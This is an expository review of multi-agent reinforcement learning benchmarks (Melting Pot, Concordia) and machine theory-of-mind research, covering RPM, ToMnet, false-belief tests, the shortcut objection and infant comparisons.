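In ordinary self-play, an agent mostly meets partners at its own level of skill. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, widened this range by bringing back old versions of the agents. RPM stands for ranked policy memory, and it works as follows:

1. After each training update, the agents play an episode, and the program records their return $R$.
2. The program saves their policies under a rank $\kappa = \psi \lfloor R/\psi \rfloor$, where $\psi$ is the width of a rank. With $\psi = 2$, for example, policies that earned 6.3 and 7.9 both go under rank 6.
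3. At the start of a new episode, with some fixed probability, the program replaces all the players' policies. It picks a rank at random for each player, and then a random policy from that rank.
4. The current policies train on the resulting games, in which beginners and experts may play side by side.

Choosing the rank first keeps the many poor policies from early training from dominating the draws. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 policies in 20 ranks, and 600 of them are in the lowest rank. A uniform draw over all the policies would pick a lowest-rank policy 60 percent of the time, but choosing the rank first reduces this to 5 percent.

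Qiu and colleagues added RPM to MAPPO, a common multi-agent algorithm, and trained agents for 200 million frames on six Melting Pot substrates, with one test scenario for each. They report that RPM improved on plain MAPPO by up to about 402 percent on average. In Pure Coordination, where players earn reward by collecting the same color as the player they meet, agents trained with RPM earned 0.76, and agents trained with a version that drew old policies without ranks earned 0.22. The ranks mattered less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents earned 10.56 with them and 9.78 without.

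The return depends heavily on the width of the ranks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it fell from 10.56 at a width of 0.02 to 4.24 at a width of 5, well below the return without ranks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good width takes several attempts. They compare widths by their returns in the test scenarios, and if they also chose the final width that way, some of the gain comes from fitting the method to the test.

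The 402 percent improvement is also over a weak baseline, since plain MAPPO did poorly in most of these scenarios. In Stag Hunt, one RPM agent earned about 14 among seven bots that hunt the stag. Leibo and colleagues' selfish A3C agent had earned 34.2 in a scenario of the same design, after a billion training steps. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that RPM made a short training run more useful without beating the best earlier results.

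*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher average returns than RPM on the same six substrates. Its method, MRDG, also keeps a pool of varied policies for training. It feeds the other players' actions into a second network that generates part of the agent's policy network, so the agent can play differently with different players. MRDG earned 233 in Clean Up, against 152 for RPM, and 12.3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against 9.8. In Stag Hunt, the difference between 14.6 and RPM's 13.7 was smaller than the spread between training runs.

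When Wang and colleagues removed the second network, the return in Stag Hunt fell to about 7. This drop gives some evidence, which a good score alone would not, that the agent uses what it sees of its co-players. But the network could be linking patterns of movement to useful responses without representing what the other players want or believe.

### The 2023 contest and its hard-coded winner

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public competition that attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. Each entry needed a population of agents for each of four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants could use 22 public scenarios however they liked, including for training. The organizers then tested the entries on 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes of each. Before the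 final, teams had ten days to submit agents, see their scores on 12 of the held-out scenarios and make changes.

Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.0, meaning they beat the best of Agapiou and colleagues' baselines. The leading teams used quite different methods. One trained its agents on the sum of everyone's rewards and added hand-written strategies. Another designed new rewards for each game. In Clean Up, for example, whenever anyone ate an apple, it rewarded the agents that had cleaned the river during the last ten steps. A third team used standard algorithms with PopArt and made training harder in stages. It also tried training against the bots from the public scenarios, but found this slowed training without helping much.

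The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training agents, and improved the rules by watching the agents play. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents walk to the nearest ripe berry, and if they see none, they replant nearby berries as red ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they prefer to collect the items that stand for defection, and confront the nearest available player once they have two items of the same kind.

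Much of the winner's code distinguishes its own agents from the bots. The contest allowed no messages, so the agents signal with their moves. In Territory: Rooms, each agent opens with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls, and treats any neighbor that does something else as a bot. Later, when two players see each other for the first time, each has to fire the claiming beam. A player that fires it more than eight times must be a bot, because there are only eight other players to signal to.

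In Clean Up, the agents first line up along the western wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the game. A cleaner leaves to eat apples if it sees no dirt for 20 steps or sees enough other players in the water.

These agents need only a crude idea of who the strangers are to play with them well enough to win. They use a password to tell teammates from other players and follow a fixed rule for treating each group. The programmers knew the rules of the games and had seen the public bots, so they did most of the reasoning about co-players before the games began.

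Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the background bots with low returns, especially when the focal agents followed hand-written rules. In one episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents removed the only bot from the game and then divided the territory between them. The organizers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns.

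The overall ranking also hid uneven results. The top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concede that ranking teams within each substrate would have prevented this. They also concede that the held-out scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they intended.

### Inferring prosocial abilities from the contest data

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the contest data which social abilities each entry had. The organizers had tagged every held-out scenario with the abilities it requires, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. If an entry scores much lower whenever a scenario requires a given ability, it probably lacks that ability.

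Some of the 16 tags always occurred together, so Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates. They then kept only the tags that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: time pressure, reciprocity, prosocial newcomers, being a visitor, forgiveness, convention following and teaching.

They fitted a separate Bayesian model to each entry. For scenario data $i$ and demand $j$, the model has two equations:

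$$\lambda_{ij} = (1 - \delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if demand $j$ is present and 0 if absent, and $\theta_j$, between 0 and 1, is the entry's ability to meet that demand. When the demand is absent, the "base chance" $\rho$ replaces $\theta_j$. The product $\Lambda_i$ is the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and observed scores follow a beta distribution around it. Because the model multiplies the seven terms, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

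A made-up example shows how the better cooperator can get the lower score. Entry X has a base chance of 0.95 and a value of 0.5 for every ability. Entry Y has a base chance of 0.85 and a value of 0.8 for every ability. The model gives these expected scores:

| Demands present | Entry X | Entry Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| One | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Average of the three | 0.42 | 0.30 |

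X wins a contest with equal numbers of these scenarios, although Y is better at everything the tags describe.

Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real entries. Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances and were stronger in some abilities, but several lower-scoring ones did better on prosocial newcomers, convention following and reciprocity. The entries differed little on teaching, forgiveness and time pressure. The researchers think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. This seems true of some trained agents as well as the hard-coded winner.

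The names of the abilities may be misleading. The tag for time pressure appeared in exactly the same scenarios as the tags for partner choice and ostracism, so the data cannot show which of the three an entry was good at. Teaching and sanctioning overlapped in the same way. The model also leaves out the substrate, so if a tag occurs mostly in Clean Up, an entry that is bad at Clean Up will appear to lack the ability.

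For several entries, the tags predicted scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues interpreted only those profiles whose model explained more than a quarter of the variation in held-out data. That test was fairly easy. They averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave most entries 16 blocks for each of the 51 scenarios, and set aside 163 of the 816 blocks for testing. Since 163 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario had blocks in both the training and test data, and probably many did. The test therefore measured how well the models predicted new episodes of familiar scenarios more than how well they predicted new scenarios. The base-chance finding fits well with what Trivedi and colleagues saw in the videos, but the individual ability profiles are much less certain.

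### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

The successor contest in 2024 ran the same kind of test in text instead of grid worlds. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe its design and results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Players in Concordia describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the game master determines what happens and sends each player their observations. The players can therefore bargain, make promises and try to persuade one another, which Melting Pot does not allow.

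There were five substrates:

- In *Pub Coordination*, friends with different preferences choose where to meet, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- In *Haggling*, fruit merchants negotiate prices.
- In *Labor Collective Action*, workers decide each day whether to strike, which helps everyone if enough of them join but costs each striker a day's wages.
- In *State Formation*, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers satisfied.
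- In *Reality Show*, contestants talk and then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

The organizers kept the resident and visitor modes and tested the agents on held-out scenarios with unfamiliar co-players. Every agent had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams couldn't win by paying for a stronger one. Teams wrote only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations or break a decision into steps.

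Of 197 participants, 25 teams submitted agents. Smith and colleagues scaled the scores from 0 to 1 using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, so the scores don't depend, as Melting Pot's do, on how well a particular exploiter trained. The average score was 0.426. Results varied widely by scenario, and in one the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent, and most did about as well or significantly worse.

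Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, and each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organizers had tagged scenarios with their demands before the contest, and they kept the tags that were not associated with lower scores, so this is firmer evidence than the link between demands and scores in the Melting Pot analysis. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the rational baseline. The weakest agents were particularly poor at discouraging antisocial behavior.

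Smith and colleagues also used a language model to analyze the agents' code and the records of play. Common failures were getting distracted from the task, making selfish choices and losing track of a goal. Some of these are failures to carry out a plan, which an agent can make even if it understands its partners. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the public ones. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and the contest used only 14 held-out scenarios, so the scores are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

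### Coping with strangers and modeling them

An agent can cope with an unfamiliar opponent without learning anything about it. In three Running with Scissors scenarios, the opponent always plays the same option: rock in one, paper in another and scissors in the third. In the 2021 results, exploiters trained on these scenarios scored 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37. Each needed to learn only one reply, such as always collecting paper against rock, and could ignore what the opponent was doing.

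In a fourth scenario, the opponent is one of the same three specialists, and the agent has to find out which. The exploiter for this scenario earned 0.00, although it had the same kind of network, including a memory, and could practice against the bots it would face. OPRE earned 0.06. Against the gullible bot, which an agent can beat with a feint, the exploiter again earned 0.00 and OPRE earned 0.02.

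Pure Coordination allows a similar check. Its three colors are worth the same, so a visitor that watches the other players and copies them should do about equally well whichever color they collect. A selfish A3C agent earned 2.7 among bots that collect the first color, 1.1 with the second and 1.6 with the third. The exploiters earned 3.7, 3.2 and 3.2. With the second color, the A3C agent earned about a third of what the exploiter did, which is roughly what it would get by carrying equal numbers of all three colors. Its results look more like a habit from training than adaptation to the other players.

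Agapiou and colleagues later found that in five scenarios of the repeated version of Running with Scissors, ACB exploiters did no better than random agents, while OPRE exploiters did well. OPRE could learn to beat these opponents when it was allowed to train against them. It is less clear how OPRE did so, since an agent can also win the repeated game by picking up patterns in past moves.

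## How a machine theory-of-mind network predicts other agents

ToMnet, designed by Rabinowitz and colleagues, uses recordings of an agent in a small grid world to predict what that agent will do next. It only observes and predicts, whereas Melting Pot measures how well agents play. Each agent is alone in its maze, so ToMnet does not have to account for interactions between agents.

### The three parts of ToMnet

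For each prediction, ToMnet receives recordings of an agent's past episodes, each in a different maze, and the start of the current episode in a new maze. The recordings show the whole maze and every action the agent took, but not which agent it is, what it finds rewarding or how far it can see.

The *character net* turns the past episodes into a short list of numbers, the character embedding. A neural network $f_\theta$ processes each episode separately, and ToMnet adds up the results:

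$$e_{\text{char},i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_{ij})$$

Here $\tau_{ij}$ is the recording of agent $i$ in past episode $j$, and $N_{\text{past}}$ is the number of past episodes. Because the embedding is a sum, the order of the episodes does not affect it. The embedding has two or eight numbers, depending on the experiment.

The *mental-state net*, $g_\phi$, processes the current episode $k$ from its start to the step before the prediction:

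$$e_{\text{mental},i} = g_\phi\big([\tau_{ik}]_{0:t-1},\, e_{\text{char},i}\big)$$

where $t$ is the current time step. This embedding is much larger, with 32 numbers for each of the maze's 121 squares, so it has the layout of a map.

The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the present state of the maze, and makes three kinds of prediction:

- the probability of each possible next action (up, down, left, right or stay);
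- the probability, for each object in the maze, that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode;
- the squares where the agent will spend its time, with earlier steps counting for more.

The last of these is called the successor representation. Suppose an agent will stand on squares A, B and C in its next three steps, and then the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.5, the squares get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.75 gives 0.57 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.14 for C. ToMnet has to predict these numbers.

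All three parts train together. The loss, or penalty, for the next-action prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability ToMnet gave to the action the agent took. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The other predictions have similar losses, and all the losses are weighted equally.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call the knowledge in ToMnet's weights a general theory of mind, and they call the embedding an agent-specific theory of mind. For example, the weights might encode that agents walk around walls and head for objects, while the embedding might encode that this particular agent prefers the blue object.

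### Random agents and a worked example

The simplest experiment used agents that ignore the maze and choose every move at random according to five fixed probabilities, one per action. Rabinowitz and colleagues created different "species" of agent by drawing these probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, with concentration parameter $\alpha$. Almost every agent takes one action nearly all the time when $\alpha$ is 0.01, while most agents spread their choices more evenly when $\alpha$ is 3.

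An ideal observer that knows $\alpha$ can calculate the probability that an agent will go left from its past actions. If $n$ of its $N$ observed actions were "left", the probability is

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{\alpha + n}{5\alpha + N}$$

Before any observation, the probability of "left" is 0.20 for either species. One observation of "left" raises it to $1.01/1.05$, or about 0.96, when $\alpha$ is 0.01, but only to $4/16 = 0.25$ when $\alpha$ is 3. After five out of five, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40, so the same evidence supports very different conclusions depending on what agents of each species are generally like.

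Without being given this formula, ToMnet made close to ideal predictions after training on 1,000 agents of one species, with up to ten past actions from each. As expected, a ToMnet trained on one species made worse predictions about another. An observer used to agents that nearly always repeat the same action will be almost certain of "left" after seeing it once, even if the new agent is choosing nearly at random.

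ToMnet also handled a mixture of the two species, where an observer has to learn an agent's species and its individual habits at the same time. Suppose half the agents come from each species. After one "left", an ideal observer should predict another with a probability of about 0.61, the average of the predictions for the two species (0.96 and 0.25). If the agent does go left again, it probably belongs to the more predictable species, and the probability of a third "left" rises to 0.84. If it goes up instead, it almost certainly belongs to the more random species, and the probability that it goes left next falls to 0.25.

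Rabinowitz and colleagues say this result should not be surprising, because earlier work had shown that networks can learn this kind of inference. These agents have no goals or beliefs, so a "theory of mind" of them is little more than a count of their past actions.

### Inferring goals and costs

The next agents pursued goals in mazes that each held four objects. Consuming an object earned a reward and ended the episode. For most agents, one object was worth close to 1 and the others close to 0. The agents lost 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. They could see the whole maze and planned their routes optimally.

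From a single past episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that qualitatively matched the agents' behavior. In a harder version, it received only one step from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with the number of steps. Even with no past episodes, its predictions were better than chance. For example, it predicted that agents would move out of corners and would take an object if it was the only one they could reach.

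Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for 20 percent of the agents. An ordinary agent loses only 0.10 by walking ten extra squares to its favorite object. One of these "greedy" agents would lose 1.5 by walking just three extra squares, which is more than any object is worth, so it usually takes the closest object.

An agent that walks a long way to the orange object probably prefers orange and is not greedy. ToMnet predicted that such an agent would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. Taking the nearest object is more ambiguous, because an ordinary agent's favorite will be the nearest of four objects about a quarter of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing an agent do this raises the probability that it is greedy from 20 to 50 percent. In these cases ToMnet's predictions were less confident, and generally had the agent taking something close by again.

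Inverse reinforcement learning, the classical approach to this problem, explicitly infers the reward function that best explains an agent's behavior. ToMnet is trained only to predict behavior, but its embeddings grouped agents by their favorite object. This is fairly good evidence that the network had learned the agents' preferences, although the test mazes and agents came from the same random process as the training ones.

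### Predicting agents that had learned by themselves

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents with deep reinforcement learning, in mazes with an extra object called the subgoal. An agent earned 1 for reaching the subgoal and 1 for its favorite object, but consuming any of the four ordinary objects ended the episode, so it had to visit the subgoal first. There were three types of agent:

- Blind agents perceived only their own last action and reward, but had a memory.
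- Sighted agents without memory saw the 5-by-5 squares around them and reacted only to what was in view.
- Sighted agents with memory saw the same area and could remember what they had seen earlier.

The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Each group came from only 30 separately trained networks, ten of each type. The researchers made four agents from each network by rearranging its inputs so that, for instance, a blue object appeared pink. ToMnet had never observed the 30 networks used for the test agents. However, the networks in both groups had the same designs and tasks, and the researchers had selected the best performers, so the test did not include unusual or incompetent agents.

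The table shows the average losses on the test agents for ToMnet and for versions with parts missing. Lower is better.

| Version | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 0.73 for the next action means that the network typically assigned a probability of 48 percent to the action the agent took, compared with 33 percent for a loss of 1.12. Guessing evenly among five actions would give 20 percent. The character net helped most in predicting which object an agent would consume, presumably because this depends mainly on a stable preference. The full ToMnet's action loss was almost the same on agents it had trained on (0.72) as on new ones.

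The researchers also gave the full network the character embeddings of other, randomly chosen agents. The action loss rose to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing, which shows that ToMnet was using the embeddings to tell agents apart.

The eight numbers in the embedding were hard to interpret, so Rabinowitz and colleagues added a penalty for the amount of information the embedding carried. This pushed ToMnet to keep only what helped its predictions. Four of the numbers then carried no information, two indicated the agent's type, and two indicated its favorite object.

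With this version, the researchers also discovered that their sighted agents without memory formed two clusters. They compared ToMnet's predictions for the two and found that one group explored mazes by following the wall on its right, and the other by following the wall on its left. Both are classic ways of getting through a maze without remembering anything. So an observer like ToMnet could help people find patterns in the behavior of other AI systems, whether or not it has anything like a theory of mind.

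### The grid-world version of the Sally-Anne test

Rabinowitz and colleagues recreated the secret transfer of the Sally-Anne test by making the four ordinary objects switch places, with a probability of 0.1, when the agent stepped on the subgoal. An agent with a 5-by-5 view could notice the switch only if it affected squares within two steps of the agent in each direction. ToMnet always received a view of the whole maze. The researchers trained it on 40 sighted agents with memory and tested it on 40 others.

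For the main test, they forced each agent along a prepared path. The agent saw its favorite blue object, walked away from it to the subgoal, and was then free to choose its next move. Without a switch, the best move was to turn back. The researchers measured how much a switch reduced the probability of turning back:

$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no switch}) - \pi(\text{left} \mid \text{switch})}{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no switch})}$$

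where "left" is the move back towards the blue object's old position. If a switch lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the reduction would be 75 percent.

The agents behaved much like Sally. When they could see the blue object's old position, a switch made them far less likely to turn back. When they couldn't, the switch had no effect on their next move, and they headed for the old position. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though it could see the object's new position in every case.

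In ordinary, randomly generated mazes, ToMnet also predicted that switches near an agent would change its next move more than distant ones. But the actual effect dropped sharply at the edge of the agent's view, while the effect ToMnet predicted faded gradually, so it wrongly predicted that distant switches would have some influence on the next move. ToMnet correctly predicted that an unseen switch would affect the agent's route later, once the agent had a chance to discover it.

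In another version, ToMnet observed agents with fields of view ranging from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 squares and had to infer from each agent's past behavior how far it could see. Its predictions varied correctly with the agent's field of view, and it predicted that short-sighted agents would react only to the closest switches.

Rabinowitz and colleagues repeated the test with a ToMnet whose training contained no switches, so it could not have memorized how agents behave after one. The results were qualitatively the same. The researchers think that watching competent agents that see only part of the world is enough for an observer to learn that agents act on their own picture of it, and they don't credit any special feature of ToMnet's design.

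### Predicting what agents report about their beliefs

In this test, ToMnet predicts behavior, so its predictions reveal a belief only if the agent is about to act on it. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore built a version that predicts beliefs directly. They first gave the observed agents an extra output for estimating where each of the five objects was at every step. For each object, the agent assigned probabilities to the 121 squares of the maze and to the possibility that the object was gone. The agents learned to make these estimates from the objects' true positions, and ToMnet then learned to predict the estimates from the agents' behavior.

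The network predicted that an agent's estimates would change after a switch within its view but not after one outside it. It also predicted that agents with a 9-by-9 view would notice more distant changes than agents with smaller views, though again with a soft boundary. Its character embeddings clearly separated blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 view from the rest, but hardly distinguished 7-by-7 from 9-by-9 views. Past behavior may reveal little about the difference between these two, or the difference may matter little for the predictions.

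An agent's estimates and actions came from the same internal state, but the estimates did not influence the actions. The labels therefore show what information the agent had, not necessarily what it used to choose its next move.

This method also requires the other agents' beliefs as training data. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that people have no direct access to what others believe, and that nobody could predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of the real world. They suggest that an observer might learn from its own mental states instead, as people perhaps do, but they did not test this.

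### An observer that sees everything and never acts

In the ToMnet experiments, the observer, ToMnet, always has information at least as good as the agent's, so it never has to predict an agent that has seen something ToMnet has not. A person who sees a colleague turn back at a closed door may infer that the colleague has read a notice on it. Rabinowitz and colleagues list this kind of inference as a challenge for future work.

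ToMnet also doesn't act on its predictions. It can't test them by doing something and watching how the agent responds, and the agents never react to being observed. Of the five ways of responding to a co-player, ToMnet may qualify as predicting and attributing, but not as expecting a response or influencing. Later systems, such as ToMCAT, use such predictions to choose actions.

ToMnet also differs from human learners in how much data it trains on. Most versions trained on 32 million examples, in two million batches of 16. Mao and colleagues report a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who compared ToMnet's ability to infer goals with a six-month-old's. To learn from as many examples, an infant would need about 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day for six months. This makes ToMnet a poor account of how infants learn, but it has little bearing on what the network has learned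 by the end of training.

Predictive success alone is weak evidence of a theory of mind, because a network similar to ToMnet can predict how cars move. *Theory of Machine Networks* (Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez, 2018) simplified ToMnet's design and trained the network to predict how cars in a racing simulator move in response to the throttle, brakes and steering. After training on 42 cars, it predicted the movements of 12 new ones with a mean squared error of 0.008, compared with 0.004 for the training cars. Its embeddings grouped SUVs together and racing cars together. Like ToMnet, it represented both the lasting characteristics of each individual and its current state, but cars have no beliefs. Evidence that ToMnet attributes beliefs therefore has to come from the false-belief test.

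### The shortcut objection

A network may pass even that test without representing anyone's mental state. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that many apparent successes of machine theory of mind may be due to shortcuts, simple rules that give the right answers without the reasoning the researchers intended. Training rewards a network only for its results, so if a shortcut produces them, nothing in the training pushes the network to represent mental states.

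Aru and colleagues' main example is an experiment inspired by chimpanzees, in which a subordinate agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it. The subordinate could have done this by learning a rule about the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food, without any notion of what the other agent saw. The researchers have the same worry about simulated false-belief tests, which a network might pass using a combination of positions and distances. They claim only that the experiments fail to rule out these shortcuts, not that the networks used them.

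The objection fits ToMnet's test well. Its agents see everything within a square window and nothing outside it, so distance alone determines what they can see. An agent with a 5-by-5 view misses the switch exactly when it happens more than two squares away. ToMnet could have learned that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move, even without switches in training, because objects that an agent has not yet come across don't affect its next move in ordinary mazes either. A rule about distance might also explain the soft boundary, but so might an imperfect grasp of what the agent sees.

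A rule about distance is not quite enough to predict that the agent will turn back, because the blue object is somewhere else in the present state of the maze. ToMnet also has to use either the earlier part of the episode, when the object was in its old place, or some habit of the agents, such as retracing their steps after the subgoal. If it keeps a record of where the agent last saw the object and uses this to predict where the agent will go, that record functions at least partly as a belief.

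An experimenter could separate the effects of distance and visibility by adding squares where agents can't see anything. After ToMnet had observed agents crossing these squares in ordinary episodes, the experimenter would swap the objects right next to an agent standing on one of the squares. ToMnet would predict a reaction if it relied on distance, but not if it tracked what the agent could see.

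Aru and colleagues don't think a cleverer task would show whether a network has a theory of mind, because a network can exploit regularities in any fixed task. They point out that the Sally-Anne test is informative about children because children learn theory of mind elsewhere, not by practicing the test. They recommend training agents in large, open-ended worlds and then examining their internal representations to see whether some part of the network represents what another agent sees or believes. Researchers could alter that part and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

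They also concede that people use shortcuts in such tasks, especially when busy with something else. An occasional shortcut therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks a theory of mind. It is more useful to test whether the system's predictions still hold in situations where the shortcut fails.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) note in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract its knowledge is. They created situations in which a model has to combine things it learned separately. These situations cover goals and preferences, but not beliefs.

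The tests follow a method from research on infants. The observer first watches eight short animations in which a simple shape moves around a grid and behaves consistently. It then sees two possible endings. The unexpected one usually looks more like the earlier animations but makes less sense. For instance, a shape might go to the same object eight times, always in roughly the same place, while ignoring a second object. The two objects then trade places. The shape is expected to pursue the same goal by following its usual object to the new place, so it is unexpected if it returns to the usual place and ends up at the other object. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. For a neural network, the researchers measure surprise by its largest prediction error.

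Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks that condense the eight animations into an embedding of the agent, an idea taken from ToMnet, though none is ToMnet itself. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next action, and Video-RNN predicts the next frame of the video. The networks trained on 80 percent of 28,000 background episodes, which included shapes that consistently preferred one of two nearby objects and shapes that moved around barriers to a single object. The table shows how often each network found the unexpected ending more surprising, with chance at 50 percent.

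| What the observer should expect | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to its usual object, not its usual place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| A preference belongs to one agent and not to a newcomer | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| An efficient agent takes a short path (endings of equal length) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Only a previously efficient agent must be efficient | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
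| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The networks were excellent at predicting short paths but poor at predicting which object an agent would choose. BC-MLP did much worse than chance on the first task because it had learned to associate the agent with a place. The other two mostly predicted that agents would go to the closer object, regardless of what the agents had done before. All three had learned the training tasks, which covered both navigation and stable preferences, but they failed when a test combined the two.

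ToMnet inferred preferences from behavior in random mazes and distinguished agents with a real preference from those that took whatever was closest. This is compatible with the benchmark result because ToMnet trained on millions of examples of the problem it was tested on, while the benchmark deliberately withholds such examples. Together, the results suggest that such networks learn to recognize preferences in familiar settings but don't acquire a general concept of preference.

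### What infants did on the same tests

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom and compared the infants with the same three kinds of network. The first experiment had 26 infants and used two tasks. The second had 58 infants and used all six benchmark tasks, though only 32 infants completed all six.

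In both experiments, the infants looked longer when an agent went to a new object in the usual place, and when an efficient agent took a needlessly long path. On the other four tasks, their looking times did not clearly differ between the endings. For example, they did not seem to expect that a preference belongs to a particular agent, or that an agent will fetch a key only when it needs one. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks may have confused the infants because the layout changed between the animations and the test, or because the infants had no experience with the key.

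Infants and networks therefore differ most clearly in the first task, where the infants followed the object and no network did. The evidence for the infants is consistent but not very strong, because the difference in looking time was only just statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049).

Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect even agents that had taken roundabout paths from the start to become efficient in a new setting. But the infants' looking times for these agents did not differ significantly between the endings. The researchers base their conclusion largely on finding no significant difference between this task and the one with efficient agents, which is weak evidence that infants treat the two alike.

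Overall, a hypothetical model that is never surprised matched the infants' pattern of surprise more closely than any of the networks did. Its distance from the infants' pattern was 0.143, compared with 0.297 for the video model, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. However, the infants showed little difference on four of the six tasks, so a model without expectations was bound to resemble them. The measure also penalized the networks for reacting more strongly than infants to inefficient paths, where the networks' expectation was correct.

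Some researchers have responded to the benchmark with Bayesian models. These models are built on the assumption that agents pursue goals more or less rationally, and they infer the goal that best explains an agent's actions. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents one such model as a solution. Stojnić and colleagues (2023) note that Bayesian models in general face the difficulty that a video does not by itself indicate which shapes are agents and which are objects. A Bayesian model's success would not vindicate ToMnet's approach, because the designers would have supplied the assumptions about agents that ToMnet was meant to learn from observation.

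### Later observers

Several researchers have kept ToMnet's setting and changed the observer. Mao and colleagues describe CogToM, a 2020 system that replaces the neural network with a model of how people make decisions from remembered examples. After a few observations, it predicted the goals and routes of agents in similar mazes with high accuracy. Another system, ToMnet+, learns an agent's social preferences from how it interacts with others.

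In a workshop paper collected in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, an open-source successor that predicts an agent's path one action at a time. They trained it on a wider variety of mazes and, hoping to make shortcuts less likely, removed the mental-state net. ToMnet-N predicted paths accurately and passed a version of the false-belief test, but they attribute this mainly to pattern recognition, noting that about 10 percent of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios.

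Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin's skepticism may be justified for ToMnet-N, but it doesn't transfer directly to the original ToMnet. Its predictions followed the same pattern when the training data contained no switches, so practice on false-belief scenarios can't explain that pattern. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin describe no comparable control or other experiment that would separate pattern recognition from inference about beliefs. Removing ToMnet's mental-state net is also a questionable remedy, because that net processes the events of the current episode. An observer needs this information to work out what the agent has and hasn't seen.

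Much of the recent work uses language models, which answer questions about stories instead of observing agents in mazes. They have the same shortcut problem. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites evidence that small changes to a story can sharply reduce a language model's accuracy. The paper combines a language model with Bayesian inverse planning, which infers goals and beliefs from actions.

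Some researchers have also looked inside the networks, as Aru and colleagues recommended. In a survey in the ToM4AI volume, Hieu Minh Nguyen describes experiments that used linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover what characters in a story believed. When researchers used them to alter the activity, the model's answers to questions about beliefs changed considerably. This is better evidence than a test score because it ties the answers to an internal representation, but that representation might still depend on superficial features of the stories.

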